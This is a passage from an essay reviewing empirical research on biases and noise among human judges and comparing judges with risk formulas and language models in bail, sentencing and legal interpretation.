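The cases in *Heart Versus Head* left the judges room to rule either way, so the result is less alarming than if they had ignored a clear rule. Some people would say that a judge should lean toward the father when the law is unclear, but a judge who does so should say that mercy is the reason, and these judges were answering a question about what a statute meant.

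The evidence on racial bias is less clear. Rachlinski and colleagues gave 133 trial judges the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly a person pairs black or white faces with good or bad words. Most white judges were quicker to pair white faces with good words, as most white Americans are. A computer then flashed words at some of the judges too fast to read consciously, including many that Americans associate with black people. The judges next read about juvenile defendants whose race the file did not mention. The flashed words made no difference on average, though judges with a stronger preference for white faces tended to be harsher after seeing them. In another case, the file stated the defendant's race, and white judges treated black and white defendants alike. Rachlinski and colleagues concluded that judges can compensate for such biases when they are motivated to.

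That result counts against the claim that good faith does not help. The judges probably saw that the case was about race and took care. They may not take the same care on a busy morning when nobody is testing them. The test is also less trusted than it once was, because a person's score often changes between sittings and predicts behaviour only weakly. Field evidence varies by place. Engel lists studies that found racial or ethnic bias in judges, but Danziger and colleagues found no significant difference between Israeli judges' treatment of Jewish and Arab prisoners.

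Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan tested whether judges' sentences are affected by moods unrelated to the case. They matched juvenile court records from 1996 to 2012 in Louisiana, the state that now uses TIGER, with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after the team lost a game it was expected to win. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games that were expected to be close. The effect came from judges who had attended the university, and it fell mostly on black defendants. This is a clear example of the influence that the argument from objectivity describes, since no judge would give a football score as a reason for a sentence. The link to the judges' own university makes coincidence less likely.

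Still, researchers who search court records for the effects of mood can test many factors, and some will appear to matter by chance. One similar result has already failed to hold up. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. Holger Spamann found coding and data errors in their work, and correcting them cut the estimate by two-thirds. When he extended the data from 4 years to 30, the effect reversed direction. Meier and colleagues still cite the temperature study beside the football one as evidence that emotional judges are harsher. Psyche's *A lawyer's view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* reports another such finding, that French courts with lay jurors tend to give longer sentences the day after national television shows crime stories. A few of these effects are probably real, but accepting all of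 them would be rash.

### Disagreement that nobody needs to hide

The influences described so far are small beside the plain differences between one judge and another. Poland provides an unusually clean measurement, because candidates for the bench sit an exam in which they all sentence the same defendant. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, analysed the work of 232 candidates. Each had 390 minutes, a court file of more than 100 pages and a career at stake, so carelessness cannot explain much. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. If we pick two of these candidates at random, the chance that they chose the same type of punishment is only

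0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05² ≈ 0.39.

Candidates who agreed on the type of sentence often disagreed about the amount, and prison terms ran from a few months to several years. Englich's experienced German judges also varied, although years of learning what their colleagues do might have made them more uniform. They read identical materials in a rape case, and their decisions ranged from acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years.

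The gap between the asylum judge who admitted 5% of applicants and the one who admitted 88% looks similar. Both judges heard Colombian applicants in the same Miami building, so differences between countries or regions do not explain it. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that, nationwide, a judge's sex and earlier career helped to predict how often applicants won. Passing moods would largely average out over hundreds of cases, so a difference that lasts for years suggests that the judges hold different views about what counts as persecution, or about how far to trust a frightened witness with no documents.

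A judge can hold such views consciously. Two asylum judges could read each other's opinions, see exactly where they disagree, and still disagree. If one of them has the law wrong, a higher court can say so. But if the law leaves the question open, their different results do not show that either judge has made an error, let alone an unconscious one.

Some of the differences may also arise because judges have different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, separate the facts of a case into those that a computer has on record and those that only a judge can see, such as an expression of remorse. They add a third category, noise, for distractions like fatigue or a defendant's manner. In a courtroom, noise is difficult to tell apart from the facts that only a judge can see, since people show remorse largely through their manner. The Polish exam removed this source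 of variation by giving every candidate the same paper file, and the candidates' answers still varied.

A judge who is stricter overall is often the more lenient one in a particular case, so we can't simply sort judges into strict and lenient. This finding comes from a study of panels in Norway, Brazil and the United States, where several judges decide the same case (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026). It is consistent with a presentation at the National Academies that ranks judges' personal reactions to particular crimes and defendants as the biggest source of noise. Hidden feelings could contribute to those reactions, but so could a considered opinion, such as that burglary is worse than fraud.

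Studies have also directly tested whether politics distorts legal judgement without people realising it. Engel reports one study in which ideology influenced the decisions of laypeople playing judges, and another in which professional judges, unlike laypeople, were unaffected by their attitudes to disputed policy questions. He also describes participants who were randomly assigned to represent one side and came to see the evidence that side's way, while believing themselves impartial. The comparison between judges and laypeople suggests that training helps judges set their politics aside, at least on prominent policy questions, but it does not show that training would also stop them from seeing the evidence one side's way.

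### Remedies that keep a human judge

If human judges err in these ways, a court can try to correct the errors before it turns to a computer. The oldest method is to have a panel of judges decide. In the experiments of Van Dijk, Sonnemans and colleagues, which Engel summarises, panels made fewer errors than individuals, and counting the members' votes was enough to achieve this. Discussion introduced no new bias and improved the decisions that members later made alone. Field studies of American courts suggest that a judge appointed by a president of the other party makes a panel's decisions more moderate. But a panel can only cancel errors that its members do not share. If all three judges hear the prosecutor ask for nine months, all three are likely to favour a longer sentence.

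For shared errors, it works better to change what judges see or when they see it. Telling them to disregard something often fails, and Engel cites several experiments in which judges had trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence. Englich suggests letting the defence speak before the prosecutor, so that judges do not hear the prosecutor's proposed sentence first. Meier and colleagues mention compulsory breaks. The State Appellate Defender Office's *Sentence Noise and Decision Hygiene* recommends structuring the decision, an approach that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call decision hygiene. A judge could assess the harm, the offender's record and the prospects of reform separately, and write down each assessment before considering the total. These measures are inexpensive, but far more people have recommended them than have tested them on real sentences.

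The United States tried a stronger measure in 1987, when it began requiring federal judges to follow the US Sentencing Guidelines, a grid with the seriousness of the offence down one side and the criminal record along the other. Each cell gave a range of months, and judges needed a special reason to go outside that range. *Noise* reports that the average sentences of two typical judges with comparable cases differed by 17%, or 4.9 months, before the guidelines and by 11%, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993.

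In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines could only be advisory. Crystal Yang, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, later examined the sentences of almost 400,000 defendants. While the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge in the same court. Once they became advisory, the gap doubled. Yang's measure differs from the earlier one, so the two sets of figures can't be directly compared, but both show that judges' sentences grew more alike under binding rules.

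The guidelines achieved less than this may suggest. Binding rules removed only about a fifth of the difference in months, and part of the discretion that judges lost went to prosecutors, whose choice of charge helps determine the sentence. The grid could also be consistently wrong. For many years it treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and black defendants, who made up most of those convicted over crack, served much longer terms as a result. Many judges were glad to be free of it. Poland has had trouble too. *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* traces unjustified disparities to discretion and holds that judges' decisions will always vary where they have it.

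A binding grid is a fixed formula that a human fills in. The American experience is therefore some evidence that formulas make sentences more alike, although no computer was needed to achieve this. It also shows how much of the benefit is lost when judges may depart from the formula.

### How much of the premise is left

The evidence best supports the claim that irrelevant things affect judges without their noticing, and that experience does not reliably protect them. This is a weaker claim than the argument makes. A random number changed the shoplifter's sentence by about three months, which is a large effect on a sentence of five to eight months, although real cases contain more to counterbalance it. Turning 20 raised the risk of prison by 3.5 percentage points. In the 2025 figures for the Israeli parole boards, the drop attributed to tiredness is about 30 percentage points, though some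 of that may still be due to the order of cases. The asylum study found the reverse, so it is doubtful that the result applies to other courts.

The evidence for the influence of motives and emotions is thinner. Sympathy can sway a judge when the law leaves a case open, and football results may have lengthened some sentences in Louisiana, but studies of passing moods often fail to hold up when other researchers check them. Racial bias is a more serious worry than any of these moods because it would disadvantage the same people every time. Experiments suggest that judges can partly correct for it when they are alert to it.

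The largest differences are between judges, such as the asylum grant rates of 5% and 88% for two judges in Miami, and they can be explained without hidden emotion. A defender of computers can still reasonably object that nobody's asylum should depend on which judge is assigned, but that is an objection to noise, whatever its cause.

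## Do formulas predict better than judges?

The case for a computer is strongest where someone can check the outcome. A released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't, so researchers can compare how often a judge and a formula predict correctly. Psychologists were making such comparisons long before anyone proposed computers for the courts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts about a person and forms an opinion, from statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines those facts. He found that the formula usually did at least as well as the expert.

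Later reviews supported him, but they found only a modest advantage for formulas. Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In about half the studies, then, the formula's main advantage was that it cost less than an expert. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered only mental health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

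Meehl recognised an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should set the formula aside. Calvin Alexander's near-blindness may have been a fact of this kind. An expert who departs from the formula only for such facts will beat it, but experts also depart from it for facts that merely seem as decisive. Much of the recent research on bail is about whether judges can tell the difference.

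A formula can beat an expert and still be rather inaccurate. Researchers often grade risk scores by the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would get 0.5 and perfect ranking would get 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a survey of six American pretrial scores with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores put roughly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Many studies also measure reoffending by rearrest, which is a less reliable outcome than a missed court date because it depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

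Some formulas may not even beat amateurs. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this comparison favors the workers, because they learned after each guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and people did considerably worse in experiments without it.

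### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison with real judges. It examines bail because the judge's task is unusually narrow. Judges in New York City decided whether to release defendants before trial according to the risk that they would fail to appear in court, leaving guilt and punishment for later. The data cover every arrest in the city from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases that led to a release decision.

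The researchers trained a prediction model on part of the data. The model was a series of decision trees, each added to correct the errors of the ones before it. It used facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record, but it did not use race. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail.

It is hard to tell whether formulas predict better than judges because of the selective labels problem. The records show what defendants did only if a judge released them. Researchers can therefore look up whether a defendant came to court if the judge released someone the model would have jailed, but they have no such record for defendants whom the judge jailed and the model would have released.

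Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record would make the model look better than it is, because a judge sees things that are not in the data. Suppose two men have identical records, but one arrives with his employer and the other announces that he is leaving for Mexico. The judge releases the first and jails the second. Under this assumption, the second man would count as being as safe as the first, and the judge would appear to have jailed him for no reason.

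Kleinberg and colleagues found a way around part of the problem. Among defendants who come to the same courtroom in the same period, chance largely determines who gets which judge, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Because lenient judges release more of them, their records show how many of those additional defendants behave after release.

In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A stricter judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80 released. Because the lenient judge released those 10, the records show whether they came to court. If 6 of them missed court, the model's version has 18 − 6 = 12 missed appearances, against 14 for the stricter judge. The model does better while jailing the same number of people, and the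 researchers don't have to guess what anyone the judges jailed would have done.

This method tests a lenient judge with a model's help, because the 10 people the judge jailed stay in jail. To estimate what a model would achieve by itself, the researchers also had to estimate how people jailed by even lenient judges would have behaved if released. They repeated the simulation under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen. The model could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the jail population unchanged, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with crime unchanged.

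These are large gains for a system that costs little to run. Sunstein concludes on the Oxford Law Blogs that the algorithm could prevent thousands of crimes without jailing any more people. But "crime" in this study mainly means failure to appear in court, so the model would mostly prevent missed court dates, not assaults. Sunstein adds, however, that people likely to flee are also likely to commit crimes.

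The judges tended to err by releasing high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and jailing low-risk defendants whose charge was serious. The extra people jailed by stricter judges came from all levels of risk. If those judges had simply been less willing to take risks, they would have jailed the next riskiest defendants instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, as D'Amato's imaginary machine does. The model did better than the judges it imitated. Such a model picks up the judges' shared biases but not their noise, so removing noise must account for some of the computer's advantage. The New York results do not show how much of that noise came from hidden emotion.

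### When is a disagreement a mistake?

A judge may also depart from a model's ranking on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that to do this, they had to assume that every judge had the same goals and the same kind of extra information, and that those goals did not vary with the defendant. Without such assumptions, almost any pattern of decisions could be reasonable. For example, a judge who releases risky young men may be predicting badly, or may think jail harms them more than it harms older men.

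Rambachan therefore examined judges one at a time and looked for decisions that no such explanation could account for. He compared defendants who were alike in characteristics that might matter to a judge apart from the risk of missing court, such as race and age. Suppose a judge releases a group of whom 40% miss court and jails another group of whom at most 30% would have done so. The judge has jailed the lower-risk group, and neither general leniency nor something seen in the courtroom can explain that. Rambachan calculated such upper limits from the records of lenient judges who had released similar people.

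He tested the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in total. At least five of them (20%) made systematic errors of this kind, treating very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. The true share may be higher, because the test catches only errors that nothing else could explain. But it could also mistake some unusual values for errors. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, mention family circumstances, which the data did not include. A judge might release mothers of small children for the children's sake, even though childcare makes them more likely to miss court. That judge might fail the test without having predicted anything wrongly.

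Rambachan then simulated handing decisions to an algorithm. When the algorithm replaced judges only where he had found errors, in the cases of very low-risk and very high-risk defendants, the results matched the judges' or were up to 20% better. When it made all the decisions, the results depended on how much weight he gave to a missed court date compared with a person in jail, and with some weights they were up to 25% worse than the judges'. These estimates are cautious because they assume the worst outcomes the data allow, but they are still a reason not to treat the New York study as proof that a computer should decide every case. New York changed its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig do not know whether their findings apply to the new system.

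### The judges who beat the algorithm

The judges in the New York study had never seen the model they were compared with. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who were shown a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues examined whether these overrides were broken-leg cases.

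A judge who prefers to release more people will often override the algorithm without predicting any worse. To allow for this, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% the algorithm ranked safest would have missed court or been arrested again. As in New York, they used differences between judges to estimate the outcomes they could not see.

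On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by tossing a coin to decide whom to override. The study covered only 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm, too few to support detailed conclusions about them.

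Still, the differences between the skilled judges and the others are suggestive. The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded facts, so they probably made better use of information the algorithm lacked. They were no more experienced, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to race and other demographic facts. The less skilled judges were also harder on people with an address in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. This looks very much like the hidden influence that the argument from objectivity describes,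 and it made their decisions worse by a standard that can be checked.

Judges in this city had little chance to learn from meeting defendants. They generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that included the score. The defendant then appeared on a video link for less than five minutes, usually without being asked anything. The study shows that most judges cannot improve on a formula by reading the same file with a few extra details, but not how they would have done after questioning the defendant properly.

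### A trial in Wisconsin

All these comparisons depend on estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. A randomised trial avoids much of that. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses one from Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score widely used in the United States. The score combines age with eight or so facts about criminal history to rate the chance that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release on a promise to return. In 1,891 cases, the trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the result.

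Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's errors. The judge was about as likely as without it to demand bail from people who would have behaved well, and to release people who then did not. In the trial's figures, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% after seeing it, so it changed the decision in about one case in eighteen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's figure of 70% for the share of recommendations that judges followed includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway. With so few decisions changed, an effect on errors would have been hard to detect even if the advice had been excellent.

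There is little sign that the advice was excellent. In cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, it was for cash bail about 36% of the time, but the judge required cash bail only 25% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that if the recommendation had been final, many more people who would have behaved well would have had to post bail, with no clear reduction in the number wrongly released.

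Whether that is worse depends on how we weigh the two errors. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the score if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who fails to appear. For violent crime, the judge was better if an unnecessary demand is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a violent crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data did not show which was better. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, so they could change.

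The Wisconsin trial made a different comparison from the other studies, so its result need not contradict theirs. Kleinberg and Angelova and their colleagues held the number of people released constant and asked whether judges or formulas gave better selections. The Wisconsin researchers compared the judge with a recommendation whose severity was already fixed. A score may rank defendants well and still do harm if its designers set the cut-off for bail too low. Choosing the cut-off is a decision about how much risk to accept, as it was with TIGER in Louisiana.

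### What judges do with advice

Even a formula that predicts better than a judge may help little if it only advises the judge. Judges who already agree with it will not change their decisions, and those who disagree may override it in the wrong cases. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but still much worse than the algorithm alone.

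Judges may also want something other than accurate prediction. Virginia gave its judges a risk score for sentencing, intended to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

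Overrides were part of the reason. Judges were often lenient with young offenders, although youth is one of the best predictors of further crime. They may have judged the risk correctly but considered young offenders less to blame. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who does the same thing, and a sentencing judge, unlike a bail judge, is allowed to take blame into account. Judges also gave more lenient sentences to people who were married or had jobs. Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than recommended, which suggests prejudice. A rule against overrides would have prevented these longer sentences, but also the more lenient ones.

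Advice can also change decisions by changing who gets the blame, even when it gives the judge no new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright explains that judges who release someone on a formula's advice have less to fear if it goes wrong. Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual habits. Misconduct hardly changed. This is good evidence that a motive unrelated to the defendant can affect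 who goes to jail, though some of the judges may have been aware of that motive.

Advice from a formula sometimes helps. Pennsylvania's parole board used forecasts from a machine-learning model, and *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* reports that they influenced its decisions and reduced both violent and non-violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a review of 22 studies in which the use of risk scores was associated with somewhat less imprisonment and reoffending. But more than half of those studies had serious weaknesses, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects on bail and sentencing have so far been modest at most.

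Some people see these disappointing results as a reason to stop judges from overriding a formula if it predicts better than most of them and their overrides lose that advantage. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automatically following the formula would have substantially reduced misconduct in the city they studied. The argument is serious there because the law gave bail judges a single goal, most of them pursued it badly, and the hearings gave them little chance to learn anything the formula had missed.

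Even in that city, full automation would replace the few judges who do better than the algorithm. A court could instead let only judges with a good record override it, or automate only the extreme cases, as Rambachan's results suggest. Setting up either system would require a long history of cases and outcomes, and someone would have to keep checking that the formula still worked.

Elsewhere the argument for taking away overrides is weaker. In Dane County, removing them would have meant more people posting bail for no clear gain in safety. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that strict obedience to the score would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption Kleinberg and colleagues took care to avoid. Even if the estimate is right, the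 state would still have had to decide whether fewer people in prison was worth some additional crime, and whether young offenders should lose the leniency that judges had been showing them.

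## Do language models judge more impartially than people?

A bail formula's predictions can be checked against what happens later, but many contested decisions have no later outcome to check them against. An appeal court, for example, has to decide what a law means, and a sentencing judge has to decide what a crime deserves. Large language models can also rule on such cases. To compare their impartiality with people's, researchers give both the same case, change a fact that should make no difference, and see whose decisions change.

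### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known of these cases comes from an experiment that predates the models. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge spent 55 minutes on it, and the lawyers' briefs focused on one easily understood point of law.

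Each judge read one of four versions of the case. The lower court's decision either agreed with precedent, the earlier rulings that courts normally follow, or did not. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, though his character had no bearing on the legal question. This design let the researchers measure the effect of each difference separately.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. Judges upheld the lower court's decision at rates that differed by 45% between the two defendants. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

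Only about eight judges read each version in this experiment, so the true gap could be a good deal smaller. The precedent was also weak, and a careful judge might set it aside. But the 91 elite American law students who later decided the same case followed the precedent and ignored the sympathy, according to *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and it behaved like the students. They called it a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the stated legal rule and disregards anything outside it, including sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model drafted for them, describes how they tried to make GPT-4o less formalist. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly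 told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has since suggested a reason in a lecture described in the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. He pointed out that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. That reasoning can omit things that influenced the decision. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy affected the judges' decisions but did not appear in their reasons. A model trained on such opinions learns how judges justify their rulings but may learn little about how they reach them.

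### A car accident

Sympathy does not always have this effect. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

The judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim. Some had to apply a rule, which sets a definite test, as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour does. Others had to apply a standard, which leaves more to judgement, as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed does.

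Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard, though some other models made mistakes. The federal judges had been right in about half the cases, roughly what random guessing between the two possible answers would achieve.

"Correct" here means what a straightforward reading of the law requires, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from that reading may be using the discretion a standard allows. Judges given a rule had less discretion, but they did not do significantly better than those given a standard. Federal judges normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one, so a real court would probably get more of them right. The result is still strong evidence that a good model can apply settled law to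 agreed facts more reliably than a judge working alone.

### 123 retired judges

Criminal sentences are harder to score than rulings on settled law. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' and were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers took this closeness as a sign that models, with suitable prompts, can sentence more accurately than human judges.

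The finding about consistency is useful, but the conclusion about accuracy does not follow. In the earlier example, five judges give sentences of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years. A model that gives 6.5 years every time is 1.5 years away from their average of 5, while the judges are on average 1.6 years away from it, so the model counts as more accurate. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the model is off by 2.5 years and the judges by 1.8 on average. A sentence close to the average protects a defendant from an eccentric judge, but not if most judges are too harsh.

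The models also looked consistent partly because there were only three of them, which leaves little room for the differences between individuals that cause much of the variation among human judges. On disputed questions of value, models can differ as widely as the two asylum judges in Miami. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and money can fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay, so they probably disagreed about how much a promise should count.

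Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and advising a client differs from judging a case. But a court that adopted one of these models would also adopt its approach to promises. On other legal tasks, models agree with one another much more. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports far more disagreement between people than between models, even across model families and prompts.

### Biases of their own

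A perfectly consistent judge could still be prejudiced. In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), language models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English than those who spoke standard American English, and recommended harsher punishments for them, although nobody had told the models the defendants' race. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as a reason to doubt that models would be impartial. It repeats a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is a recent model.

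Like the people in the original experiment, the models judged white defendants more harshly than black ones, and rated guilt as more likely when there were five allegations instead of one. They also rated it as more likely when the accuser had come forward sooner, which had hardly affected people's ratings. On average, the models rated the probability of guilt at 64% and people rated it at 59%, but the models voted to convict only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. The models seem to have applied a higher standard of proof.

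Some of these effects are more clearly biases than others. A defendant's race is irrelevant to guilt, but outside a courtroom most people would treat five separate accusers as evidence. Most legal systems restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, and the models may have done so too.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models on other facts that should not matter. All five rated a student as more moral if a classmate had broken her iPad, and this effect was stronger in four of them than it is in people. In a discrimination case, people awarded employees about three times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, and the models awarded between about one and a half and three times as much. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influences people.

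Liu ran each prompt only about ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain. A larger award against a prestigious company may not be a bias if that company is also richer, because a small award might not deter it. The spread is more worrying, since one model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million on nearly identical facts. A court that used this model would have to fix its settings or average many runs before it could claim to have removed noise.

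A bias toward the powerful would be harder to notice. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numerical estimates of what is legally reasonable, such as how many weeks someone should wait for a criminal trial or how many days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they were more uniform than people's answers and tended to favour the government and corporations. They were also closest to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. Patel and colleagues want more research before anyone relies on these patterns. If the patterns are real, each answer would look sensible by itself, and only someone who compared hundreds of cases would see the bias.

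Models do not always ignore emotion either. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict after 14% of the statements and a milder one after 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash's changes were mostly toward milder verdicts.

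Emotion may not explain all of this, because the statements also included justifications such as self-defence. Wu also found that the simulated jurors favoured defendants with backgrounds like their own. This partly shows that the models followed instructions, since each was told to play a person with a particular history and political outlook. It also suggests that a few lines in a prompt can change how a model judges, even though Posner and Saran could not get GPT-4o to abandon its formalism. The effect of such lines is hard to predict. When Rizner's models had to act as the client's lawyer, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often.

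### The better advocate

In most courts two sides argue before the judge, who should respond to good arguments without simply rewarding the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how well language models do this. The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Four models wrote arguments as advocates, and 20 judges, which were other models or variants of the same ones, decided who should win. The study assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate's skill was unrelated to the merits of its case.

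If the advocate made no difference, each would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases that two advocates won against each other, and n is the number of cases they argued. If one won 75 out of 100, p would be 50/200, or 0.25. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model was judging. Large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were near the lower end. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

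A low p is not always a good sign, because a model that cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one will choose more or less at random and will also appear hard to sway. Skilled lawyers presumably have an advantage before human judges too, though Suttle and Lillis did not measure its size. Wu mentions that some lawyers already rehearse before simulated juries, but a lawyer who knew which model would decide a case could rehearse on the model itself. The lawyer could try hundreds of versions of an argument and file the one that won most often, and the richer side could afford more attempts.

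### Does a model know what words mean?

Some judges hope to use language models more narrowly, to make the reading of legal texts more objective. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, consulted models on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judges often look for a word's ordinary meaning, usually by relying on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. A model is trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so its answer might be evidence of how people in general use the word.

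Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that asking a language model what a legal term means does not remove the judge's own choices. Someone still has to choose the model and word the question, and slight changes in the question's format can produce a very different answer. They also argue that applying a legal term is partly a judgement about what ought to happen. For example, how people use the word "landscaping" does not settle whether an insurer should pay for an injury on a trampoline. Finally, they object that even if a model reported popular usage perfectly, the people whose writing trained it would have no authority from voters to decide what the law means.

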